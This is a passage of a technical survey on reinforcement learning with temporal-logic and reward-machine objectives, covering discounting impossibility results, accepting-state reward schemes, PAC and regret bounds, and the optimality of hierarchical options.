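In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show that no way of designing discounted rewards is guaranteed to avoid the problem on slippery floors if the agent does not yet know the transition probabilities. They consider procedures that turn a task into a reward machine and a discount factor using the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities. A procedure preserves optimal policies if, whatever the probabilities are, every policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Their Theorem 1 states that no procedure of this kind preserves optimal policies even for "eventually b", one of the simplest co-safe tasks.

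The proof uses an environment with a start, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. Action 1 leads from the start to the goal with probability p, and otherwise to the dead end. Action 2 leads to the waiting room, where at each step the agent stays with probability w and otherwise moves to the goal.

1. Suppose some machine and discount γ work for all values of p and w, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If p = w = 1, action 1 always reaches the goal and action 2 never does. Action 1 must then have the higher return, by some margin ε.
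2. All rewards after step t add up to at most γ<sup>t</sup>/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2.
3. Lower w to just below 1, so that the agent is almost certainly still waiting after t steps. The return of action 2 is now at most the reward for t steps of waiting, plus γ<sup>t</sup>/(1 − γ), plus ε/8. Yet the agent leaves the room eventually with probability 1, so action 2 has become certain to reach the goal.
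4. Lower p to just below 1, so that the return of action 1 stays at least ε/4 above the first two of those terms. Action 1 now sometimes fails, but its return is still higher by at least ε/8. The machine therefore prefers the worse action, which contradicts the assumption.

With a reward of 1 on completion, p = 0.99 and a 0.001 chance per step of leaving the waiting room, action 1 returns 0.99. Action 2 returns 0.09 at a discount of 0.99 and 0.91 at a discount of 0.9999. A discount of 0.99999 is just high enough to make action 2 better, but if the chance of leaving falls to 0.0001, action 2's return at that discount drops to 0.91.

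The proof does not rely on a reward machine having finitely many states, so it covers every reward that depends on the history, provided the discount is fixed. It does not contradict the translation by Camacho and colleagues, because that translation reproduces the rewards that a designer attaches to formulas. A discounted reward for satisfying a formula is a different quantity from the probability of satisfying it. The proof fails under determinism because steps 3 and 4 need probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

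### Dropping the discount

For a finite task, one option is to set γ to 1. With a single reward of 1 on completion, a policy's return then equals its satisfaction probability, which is 0.9 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour. Alur and colleagues get the same values from the long-run average reward per step. Their machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after completion, so the average is 1 for a trajectory that completes the task and 0 for one that does not. For a safety task, it gives 1 on every step until a violation and 0 from then on.

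The objective is now correct, but without a discount the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, warn that undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck at a false one. For example, an agent that walks into a wall earns no reward and stays in the same square, so the update target for that move is the highest Q-value for that square. If every Q-value starts at 1, the value of that move stays at 1 however often the agent tries it.

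An agent that always takes an action with the highest value can fail even when the values are correct. Where success is certain, walking into a wall also has value 1, because the agent can still deliver the coffee afterwards, but a policy that always chooses the wall never delivers it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) break such ties in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by choosing at random among all the highest-valued actions, so that the agent eventually makes progress.

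### Tasks that never finish

A patrol never finishes, so the agent can't be rewarded for completing it. The specification GF A requires the agent to keep visiting A forever, but the frequency of the visits doesn't matter. The Büchi automaton for GF A takes an accepting transition at every visit. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first never fails and takes an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has an even chance of taking an accepting transition on every step or never taking one. The first policy is better because it is certain to satisfy the specification.

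In the product of the environment and the automaton, an end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the agent ends up in some end component with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the specification is therefore the highest probability of ending up in an end component where the agent meets the acceptance condition.

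A discounted reward for each accepting transition can favor a policy that fails the task, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the task is to keep returning to A squares in a building, with γ = 0.9. One route crosses three A squares on the first three moves, then traps the agent in a room with no A squares. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A patrol that reaches A on every tenth move forever completes the task, but its return is only about 0.59.

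Tasks such as FG A have no deterministic Büchi automaton, so they need a Büchi automaton with jumps that read no label. The usual kind, called limit-deterministic, never accepts before the jump and has only deterministic transitions after it. For FG A, the automaton keeps accepting after the jump while the agent remains at A, and enters a dead state at the first label without A.

When the agent jumps, it is in effect guessing that it has arrived and will stay. If it jumps too early, the automaton rejects the run even when the trajectory satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot take back the guess but can make a better one in the next episode.

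Because of such wrong guesses, the probability of acceptance in the product can be lower than the true satisfaction probability, but never higher. For suitable automata, the best policy in the product achieves the true maximum satisfaction probability. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls automata with this property "good-for-MDP". These automata cover all ω-regular objectives, which include every LTL formula and some properties that LTL cannot express.

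### Why the early rewards failed

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) used Rabin automata in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave a positive reward in the good set and a negative one in the bad set, and ran the learner once for each pair. By their Theorem 1, if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, then for at least one pair the learner will find such a policy, provided the discount is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

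Hahn and colleagues found two counterexamples. One is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in a corner, the opposite corner is bad, and the other two cells are good. The agent must reach one of the good cells and stay there forever without entering the bad one. The action "rest" keeps the agent in place, while "go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p. Going once and then resting always succeeds.

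However, each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair, so a reward built from one pair makes the agent aim for only one of these cells. If it lands in the other, it tries again and risks the bad corner. Let x be its best chance of reaching the good cell in its starting row. It gets there directly with probability p, or returns to the start through the other good cell with probability (1 − p)². Therefore x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). For the good cell in the starting column, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p). With p = ½, both probabilities are two thirds, and neither reward leads to the policy that always succeeds.

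The other counterexample has a single pair with an empty bad set, which makes it an ordinary deterministic Büchi condition. The agent must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. One action guarantees this. Another is a gamble that pays off with probability p and, if it does, leads to more frequent visits to green. For p above one half, the gamble has the higher average reward. Raising the discount factor towards 1 doesn't change the result, because close to 1 the policy with the higher average reward also has the higher discounted reward.

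Alur and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that no choice of rewards avoids this problem in every environment, if the machine's rewards are averaged and depend only on labels and the machine state. Their example is the task "b infinitely often". To rank policies correctly, the machine must give a higher average reward in any loop where b always holds than in any loop where it never does. Since the machine has finitely many loops, there is a smallest gap between the two averages. In some environments, a policy that is certain to complete the task makes b hold so rarely that its average reward almost equals that of a loop without b. A riskier policy that very probably leads to b on every step, but may never reach it, then has a higher average reward. The theorem does not rule out a machine tailored to a particular environment's states and actions.

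### Sending accepting transitions to a sink

Hahn and colleagues repaired the scheme by adding an absorbing state, the sink, to the product MDP in which the agent learns. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues normally with probability ζ. The agent maximises the undiscounted probability of reaching the sink. A simulator can implement this by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition, which doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities.

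A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, whether they come often or rarely. The scheme errs only on runs with finitely many. A run that would take k of them and then fail reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ<sup>k</sup> instead of 0. For a policy with acceptance probability a that takes on average f accepting transitions before it settles into its final loop, the proof gives

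a ≤ P(sink) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

We only need to consider policies that pick one fixed action in each product state, and there are finitely many of these. Let δ be the gap in acceptance probability between the best of them and the next best, and let f<sub>max</sub> be the largest f. If (1 − ζ) · f<sub>max</sub> is smaller than δ, the error cannot make a worse policy rank above the best one, so any policy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability.

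Both quantities depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose the best policy succeeds with probability 0.90 and the next best with 0.89, while some policy takes 50 accepting transitions on average before it settles. The bound then requires ζ above 0.9998. If the gap between the two best policies were 0.001 instead of 0.01, ζ would have to be above 0.99998.

However, if some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only a policy that never fails can reach the sink with probability 1. Such a policy existed for 19 of the 21 models that Hahn and colleagues tested.

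Even then, a learner with limited data may need a high ζ. In one of their models, the learner chooses between a chain that is full of accepting transitions but ends in failure and a chain that has none but ends in success. After 20,000 episodes at low ζ, Q-learning could not tell the chains apart, so it chose at random and succeeded half the time. It found the right chain only when ζ was closer to 1.

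### Discounting at accepting states

*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) keeps rewards on the accepting states. Its automata can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit each one infinitely often. If the task is to patrol A, B, C and D, the agent earns a reward at A and then nothing more there until it has visited the other three. One of the paper's test formulas needs 5 automaton states in this form and 11 as a deterministic Rabin automaton.

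Theorem 4.3 of Hasanbeig and colleagues states that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. According to Alur and colleagues, Hahn's group showed that this can fail for a discount strictly below 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues replied that their algorithm works in episodes and allows a discount of exactly 1. A later version, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023), includes the condition in the theorem, which states that the result holds for some discount "close enough to 1". The paper does not give a way to compute that discount.

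The 2023 paper also suggests applying a discount η only where the agent earns a reward, and none elsewhere. Waiting then costs nothing. If each reward is 1 − η, a run with k rewards returns

(1 − η)(1 + η + … + η<sup>k−1</sup>) = 1 − η<sup>k</sup>

This equals the probability of reaching Hahn's sink when ζ = η, so the two schemes make the same error on runs that fail after some early successes. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that the rescaled return equals the maximum satisfaction probability for a discount close enough to 1. By this calculation, the two are generally equal only in the limit as the discount approaches 1, because a run that fails after one reward still contributes 1 − η. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), by Hahn's group, also combines a discount below 1 with a discount of exactly 1 on steps without reward.

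A discount of 1 on some steps brings back the false solutions of undiscounted learning. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid them by using two discounts below 1. They apply γ<sub>B</sub> at accepting states and γ, which is much closer to 1, everywhere else. The reward at an accepting state is 1 − γ<sub>B</sub>. As γ approaches 1, γ<sub>B</sub> must also approach 1, but more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ<sub>B</sub>) tends to 0. They prove that the value of every policy then tends to the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

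For instance, with γ = 0.9999 and γ<sub>B</sub> = 0.99, a patrol that never fails and visits an accepting state on every tenth step has a value of about 0.918, measured at such a visit. Suppose the agent can instead take a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.95. If it succeeds, the agent visits an accepting state on every step forever, and if it fails, the agent gets no reward. The gamble has a value of about 0.95, so the agent chooses it over the patrol. With γ = 0.999999 and γ<sub>B</sub> = 0.999, the patrol's value rises to about 0.991, and the agent chooses the patrol.

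This scheme amounts to ordinary discounted learning in a slightly altered environment. Alur and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that an extra chance of moving to an unrewarded sink state can replace the stronger discount used at some states, if the rewards there are scaled up to compensate. Their impossibility proof for discounted reward machines does not apply here because it assumes a fixed environment. But the scheme preserves optimal policies only when γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities, as Hahn's does only when ζ exceeds a threshold.

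### How close to optimal is close enough

In 2021, Alur and colleagues knew of no translation from LTL to rewards that avoided this dependence, and described the usual practice as picking a large default value. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still objects that it is unclear how to choose the parameters that such optimality guarantees depend on. If they are set extremely close to 1, the agent needs more experience to tell policies apart. With ζ = 0.9999, for example, the agent reaches Hahn's sink on average once in 10,000 accepting transitions.

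These theorems also concern policies that are exactly optimal for the reward, but a learner that stops after finitely many steps may have only a nearly optimal one. With discounted rewards, small errors in the estimated probabilities usually cause only small losses, but in safety tasks they can cause large ones. Alur and colleagues describe an environment where repeating one action keeps the agent safe forever and taking the other leads to a violation. If the relevant probabilities fall from 1 to 1 − δ, repeating the safe action eventually leads to a violation with probability 1, however small δ is. The best policy then switches to the other action, which has satisfaction probability 0 in the original environment.

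The paper's Theorem 8 follows from this. It covers translations that take at most one step in the real environment for each step in the altered one. No such translation turns safety tasks into discounted rewards so that a nearly optimal return always ensures a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. The same fragility rules out PAC guarantees for safety tasks, as the next section discusses.

### Discounted satisfaction as the goal

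Another response is to stop using the satisfaction probability as the target. A discount of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance after each step that the episode ends early. On this reading, the detour's return of 0.83 is the probability of delivering the coffee before an interruption. If interruptions do occur at that rate, the shortcut is the right choice.

This goal can also distinguish policies that the satisfaction probability treats as equal. In one experiment by Hasanbeig and colleagues, a robot had to patrol forever without hitting an obstacle, but one action in five went wrong at random. Every round carried some risk of a collision, so every policy had satisfaction probability 0, whether the robot crashed at once or patrolled for years. Their algorithm still returned the policy closest to satisfying the task, according to a separate measure based on the accepting sets the policy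 visits. A discounted goal would rank a long patrol above a short one without such a measure.

Discounted goals are also easier to learn. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, events beyond some fixed horizon can change its value by no more than that tolerance. With a reward of 1 on completion and a discount of 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps is worth at most 0.01. They prove that the objectives of reward machines and of Bozkurt and colleagues are PAC-learnable when the discounts are fixed and the goal is the discounted value itself. This result does not guarantee anything about the probability of satisfying the original formula.

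The designer then has to accept that discounting makes later violations count for less. Suppose the task is never to break a decoration, and a violation at step n carries a penalty of γ<sup>n</sup>. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a breakage at step 1,000 is about 0.00004. An agent would accept breaking a decoration for certain at that step to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of breaking one on its first move.

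## What can be promised after finitely many samples

The convergence theorems for Q-learning describe an agent with unlimited experience. For finite experience, researchers use two stronger guarantees, PAC bounds and regret bounds.

### PAC guarantees and regret

For a PAC guarantee, the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The user must be able to calculate N in advance from ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions. Many definitions also require N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Alur and colleagues use a variant in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and at most N of these policies may be more than ε from optimal.

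Regret measures the reward an agent loses while it learns. If g\* is the best possible average reward per step, the regret after T steps is T·g\* minus the reward collected. Suppose the coffee task restarts after each delivery and the best loop takes ten moves, so g\* is 0.1. An agent that makes 900 deliveries in 10,000 steps has a regret of 100. When regret grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts it by a factor of ten.

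### Regret bounds with a reward machine

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) study the average-reward setting with reward machines whose transitions may be random. In their example, a washing machine starts with probability 0.95 when the agent has an access card. The agent sees its grid square and the reward machine's state but does not know the transition probabilities of either.

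The UCRL-PRM algorithm keeps a set of models that are statistically compatible with the data so far. It picks the policy with the highest average reward in any of these models and follows it until the number of visits to some square-action pair, or to some pair of machine state and label, has doubled. It then recomputes the policy. If a policy doesn't earn the reward its model predicted, the data it produces rule out that model. Like CRM, the algorithm pools its experience of a move across all machine states.

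The bounds use the number of squares O, actions A and machine states Q, and the largest number E of labels that matter in any one machine state. They also use the diameter D of the product MDP. To find D, take the quickest policy for getting from one pair of square and machine state to another, and then the longest expected time over all such journeys. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most:

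- D·Q·O·√(AT) for a standard algorithm that ignores the machine's structure;
- D·√((O²A + Q²E)·T) for UCRL-PRM with a probabilistic machine;
- D·O·√(AT) for its version for deterministic machines.

The last bound depends on Q only through D. This can still be too pessimistic, so Bourel and colleagues define a restricted diameter, which counts only journeys between machine states that the agent can reach in one step from its current pair. In their example of Q machine states in a ring, D grows in proportion to Q but the restricted diameter stays constant, so the main term of the regret bound improves by a further factor of Q. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(D·O·A·T) on every deterministic machine.

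These bounds become informative only after many steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed T, and a bound above T adds no information. With 108 squares, four actions and a diameter of 50, D·O·√(AT) drops below T only after about 117 million steps, even with the constants and logarithms left out.

The proof also requires D to be finite, so the agent must be able to recover from every mistake. If breaking a decoration permanently ended the task, D would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing. The algorithm does not take D as an input, but a user needs D to calculate the bound, and D depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

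Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, consider episodes of fixed length H and give the agent the whole machine, including its probabilities. That is a natural assumption when a person has written the machine. Their regret compares the expected return of the agent's policy in each episode with that of the best policy. With probability at least 1 − ρ, it is at most

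72·ι·√(OAHT) + 2500·H²·O²·A<sup>3/2</sup>·ι² + 4H·√(Tι), where ι = ln(6QOAT/ρ)

The machine size appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 2 machine states to 2,000 adds about 7 to ι. This is because the algorithm averages over the machine's next states with the known probabilities for each square the agent might reach, which leaves errors only in the estimated probabilities of moving between squares. For long enough runs, and if OA is at least H, the bound matches the known lower bound of order √(HOAT) up to a logarithmic factor.

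However, the constants are very large. For the office with H = 50, two machine states and ρ = 0.05, the middle term alone is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ after 10¹⁵ steps, more than the total reward any agent could have collected. The algorithm did better than earlier methods in experiments, so the theorem is best read as a statement about scaling.

### Q-learning with options

Both of those algorithms estimate a model of the environment. In October 2026, *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* gave the first finite-time bounds for average-reward Q-learning with options and applied them to reward machines, where each transition between machine states defines an option that ends when the machine state changes.

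The bounds are on the span of the error, defined as half the gap between the largest and smallest entries of Q<sub>k</sub> − Q\*. Adding a constant to every entry of Q<sub>k</sub> changes neither the span nor the choice of option. After k rounds of updates, the expected squared span falls like 1/k, up to logarithmic factors, so reaching an expected span of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

Inter-option learning updates an estimate only when an option ends, while intra-option learning updates after every move. The inter-option bound grows linearly with the number of machine states and the intra-option bound only logarithmically, because inter-option learning must also estimate how long each option lasts.

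Both growth rates assume that J and a shrinkage factor stay fixed. J is the number of successive Bellman updates after which the span of the difference between any two tables is sure to shrink, and the factor is how much it shrinks. The bounds contain J⁴, and J can in principle be as large as the number of combinations of state and option, so a bigger machine could also worsen the bounds by increasing J. In a test with four connected rooms, J values of 6 and 5 gave the best trade-off, and learning was faster than with J = 1.

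The theorem assumes that every policy for choosing options leads the agent into the same recurrent set of states, whatever the starting state. The office environment violates this if the options are single moves, because a policy can make the agent walk into the west wall forever from one square and into the east wall forever from another. Options that reliably reach the coffee and then the office avoid the problem. Each round must also update every combination of state and option from fresh trajectories, which requires a simulator that can start in any state. The learned policy converges to a hierarchically optimal one, which is the best way of choosing among the given options.

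The paper also corrects earlier finite-time proofs for ordinary average-reward Q-learning. Those proofs estimated the effect of several Bellman updates by following the actions that currently looked best. Suppose action a has an estimated value of 1 and leads to a state worth 0, while action b has an estimated value of 0 and leads to a state worth 10. Two exact updates take the 10 into account, but a simulated path follows a and reaches the state worth 0. The estimate is therefore biased, although the earlier proofs treated it as unbiased.

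| Result | Objective and knowledge | Growth with machine size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourel and colleagues, probabilistic machine | Average reward, machine probabilities unknown | Through Q²E under the root, and through D | Every pair reachable from every other |
| Bourel and colleagues, deterministic machine | Average reward | Only through the diameters | Every pair reachable from every other |
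| Lin and Zhang | Episodic reward, machine known | Logarithmic | Fixed episode length |
| Inter-option Q-learning | Average reward, options given | Linear for fixed J and shrinkage | One recurrent set, simulator |
| Intra-option Q-learning | Average reward, options given | Logarithmic for fixed J and shrinkage | One recurrent set, simulator |

All of these results allow actions to have random outcomes, as on a slippery floor. They also assume that the labels are a fixed function of the agent's observations and actions.

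### Which formulas are learnable

Lin and Zhang also prove a result that suits compositional learning, where new tasks arrive after training. An agent can explore without any reward and later compute a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward, given a planner that can solve a known model. Exploration takes on the order of O⁵A³H²G²/ε² episodes, where G is the largest expected total reward of any trajectory. The proof adds up the errors in the estimated transition probabilities over the H steps of an episode, and because H is fixed, small errors have only a limited effect.

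Most LTL formulas have no such H. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that it is decided within a fixed horizon. "Coffee and then the office within 100 steps" is therefore PAC-learnable, but the same task without a deadline and "never break a decoration" are not.

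The positive result, that finitary formulas are PAC-learnable, has a short proof. A finitary formula can be converted into a reward that the agent collects within H steps of the product MDP, and PAC algorithms for finite-horizon rewards already exist.

The negative half uses two environments that an agent cannot tell apart. In both, the agent has coffee and stands between two doors, one leading to the office and the other onto a decoration. The left door leads to the office in the first environment, and the right door does in the second. Each push opens the chosen door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. An agent that pushes only the office door delivers the coffee with probability 1 for any p > 0.

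1. With N pushes, the chance that no door opens is at least (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. In that case the agent has seen exactly the same thing in both environments.
2. Every policy eventually opens a door, and the door that delivers the coffee in one environment breaks a decoration in the other. A policy's two success probabilities therefore add up to 1. For ε below one half, no policy is near-optimal in both environments, so a learner that has seen no door open has at most an even chance of being right in at least one of them.
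3. In that environment the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. To keep this below δ it needs N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the minimum is 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no N calculated from the numbers of states and actions is large enough for every p. The theorem also covers learners that can sample any action in any state, and policies that use the whole history.

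A discount removes the problem by reducing the value of the coffee behind a very sticky door to nearly zero. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, the correct door has a value of about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one loses less than any reasonable ε. This fits Yang and colleagues' condition that events beyond some fixed horizon barely change the value. They show that this condition is sufficient but not necessary for learnability.

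For non-finitary formulas, the proof uses a loop of labels that the agent can repeat any finite number of times without settling the outcome. Repeating empty labels forever violates the coffee task, but after any finite number of them the agent can still fetch and deliver the coffee. Repeating them forever satisfies G ¬d, but a decoration can always break later. Every formula that is not safe has a loop of the first type, and every formula that is not co-safe has one of the second. Every non-finitary formula therefore has at least one such loop, because finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe. Putting the loop's labels on the states where the agent waits gives a version of the two doors for that formula.

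### The effect in experiments, and a second proof

Yang, Littman and Carbin tested the algorithms of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues on the two-door environment, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. They ran each setting repeatedly to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of optimal. In the results shown for Bozkurt's method, that frequency rose from 0 to 1 for every p, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. A user who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell from these results how many samples are enough. The results were similar for the other algorithms and in a second environment adapted from Sadigh's work.

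They describe the growth in the number of samples as exponential. But p shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential across those settings. The theorem requires only this slower kind of growth.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety tasks have no PAC algorithm, even if N can be any function of the known quantities. In their environment, the agent can stay in its first room or move permanently to a second. In one version, the first room is safe and the second has a chance δ of causing a violation at each step, so staying there eventually causes one. In the other version the roles are reversed, so no policy is near-optimal in both.

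They then imagine running the learner in a third version, where both rooms are perfectly safe. They take N from the supposed guarantee and choose δ small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the first 2N + 1 steps pass without incident in each dangerous version. The guarantee also holds with probability 0.9. So in at least 80 per cent of runs in the safe version, at most N of the first 2N + 1 policies are wrong for the first dangerous version, and likewise for the second. No single run can meet both conditions, because each policy is wrong for at least one of the two dangerous versions. The two shares can therefore add up to at most 100 per cent, which contradicts the total of at least 160 per cent that the guarantee implies. A similar argument works for reaching a goal.

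### What extra knowledge restores the guarantee

The impossibility depends on p being unknown and arbitrarily small, so knowing a lower bound on p can remove it. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) compares several ways to do this.

Brázdil and colleagues (2014) assume that the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. If this is 0.001 and pushing a door can open it at all, about 3,000 pushes will open it with probability at least 95 per cent. The learner can therefore infer that a transition that has not appeared after enough trials probably does not exist.

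Fu and Topcu (2014) give the learner the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the two-door example, the agent can then choose correctly without pushing either door, because the graph shows where each one leads. The graph no longer helps if one door, when it opens, leads to the office with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, both otherwise lead onto the decoration, and the agent doesn't know which door is better. Both possible environments then have the same graph, so the agent again needs on the order of 1/p pushes to learn anything. Even when the graph is known, therefore, a sample bound must involve some measure of time. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe Fu and Topcu's guarantee as depending on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state.

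Voloshin and colleagues (2022) assume a generative model, a simulator that can sample any action in any state. This helps when an agent would otherwise struggle to reach the relevant states. A simulator cannot be enough alone, because the impossibility theorem holds even when the agent has one. Any valid guarantee of this kind must also depend on a limit on how rare the important transitions are.

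Perez and colleagues use the ε-recurrence time instead. Under a fixed policy, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a trajectory of length T has visited every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the maximum over all policies that pick one fixed action in each state. After T steps, the agent's history usually shows which states it will keep visiting forever. For the two doors with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000.

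The ω-PAC algorithm works on the product MDP and treats every state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it k times. It assumes that unknown pairs lead straight to success, computes the best policy under that assumption, follows it for T steps and starts again. This optimism leads the agent to explore unknown pairs. The algorithm stops when its policy can visit only known pairs within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is then within 6ε of optimal. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the current policy is more than 9ε from optimal on at most order |S|³·|A|·T³/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

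One of their tests shows how conservative the theorem is. It used a small gridworld with a patrol task, 12 product states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, which guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of optimal. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. In another test, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

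A user who knows only the smallest transition probability can use it to bound the recurrence time T, but this general bound is very loose. In the same gridworld, the smallest probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps when the true recurrence time is 19.

For goals the agent must eventually reach, Ashok, Kretinsky and Weininger (2019) also use the smallest transition probability, but they do not promise a particular ε in advance. Their algorithm runs for a set time and returns a policy with whatever ε it has established by then. That ε may be 1, which makes the guarantee worthless.

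### Does the impossibility survive deterministic dynamics?

It does not, provided the agent knows that the dynamics are deterministic. Each door then either opens on the first push or never opens, so the agent can find out which by pushing each door once.

The same reasoning covers every LTL formula. Suppose the agent can return to the start at will, as both impossibility proofs allow, and sees its state and the correct, static label. Trying a state-action pair once is then enough to learn its only outcome. The office has 108 × 4 = 432 such pairs, and the agent can reach any untried pair it has discovered in at most 107 moves and try it with one more, so 46,656 steps are enough to map everything within reach. The agent can then combine the map with the automaton and search for a path to an accepting loop. The resulting policy is exactly optimal with certainty, so ε and δ are both zero, but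 the agent may have broken every decoration in the office while exploring.

A user who knows the number of states can calculate this limit in advance. The agent doesn't need the number to decide when to stop, because the map is complete once the agent has tried every action in every state it has found and none leads anywhere new. The number can be very large when an event depends on a long history. For example, a door that opens on exactly the millionth push is deterministic, but its state must include a counter with a million values, and the sample limit grows accordingly. If the agent cannot see the counter, what it observes is not a deterministic MDP, and the argument does not apply.

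An agent cannot establish from finitely many samples that its environment is deterministic. In the proof by Alur and colleagues, the learner fails even in a fully deterministic environment, because the noisy alternatives would have produced the same data. Suppose an agent has pushed a door 1,000 times and it has never opened. If each push had a 0.003 chance of opening the door, this would still happen about one time in twenty, and the door would have a 95 per cent chance of opening at least once in the next 1,000 pushes. More failed pushes lower the probability of opening that the agent cannot rule out, but never to zero. Establishing determinism therefore requires knowledge of how the environment works, such as the source code of a gridworld.

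## Running subtask policies in sequence

An agent that runs one subtask policy after another can take a poor route even in a deterministic building that it has mapped completely, because the best policies for the subtasks do not always combine into the best policy for the full task.

### Three kinds of optimality

Suppose the building has two coffee machines, one 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, the other 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. A policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearer machine, so the delivery takes 3 + 12 = 15 steps. The best policy uses the farther machine and takes 5 + 4 = 9 steps. One of the shortest routes from the nearer machine to the office leads back through the starting square and past the other machine.

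Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, distinguish three kinds of optimality, following definitions that Dietterich gave in 2000:

- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask taken alone, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses.
- A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more. When the options are fixed, this means the best way of choosing among them.
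- A policy is globally optimal if no policy of any kind earns more.

The number of steps in the example depends on the kind of optimality and on the options:

| Options | Recursively optimal | Hierarchically optimal | Globally optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get coffee quickly", "go to the office" | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| "Go to the nearer machine", "go to the farther machine", "go to the office" | 15 | 9 | 9 |

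In the second row, the recursively optimal policy treats "get coffee" as a subtask that chooses between the two machines by counting only the steps to the coffee. The hierarchically optimal policy chooses the machine by counting the steps in the whole delivery.

The first row assumes that the option policies are fixed. If they can change, the hierarchy also allows a "get coffee" policy that walks to the farther machine, and the hierarchical optimum in that row is also 9 steps. Work on options usually treats the policies as fixed. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* does so, and adds that global optimality also requires each option to be optimal for its subtask, a condition that depends on the options and not on the learning algorithm. In the coffee example, this condition is not enough if a subtask counts only its own steps, because the quickest "get coffee"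 policy is optimal for its subtask but the nine-step delivery needs a slower one.

### Why HRM can settle on a detour

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, learns one option for each edge of the reward machine. In their example, the machine for delivering both coffee and mail has nine edges: five lead to a different state and four loop back to the same one. In their experiments, they leave out the loops and the edges for broken decorations, because no good policy would choose them.

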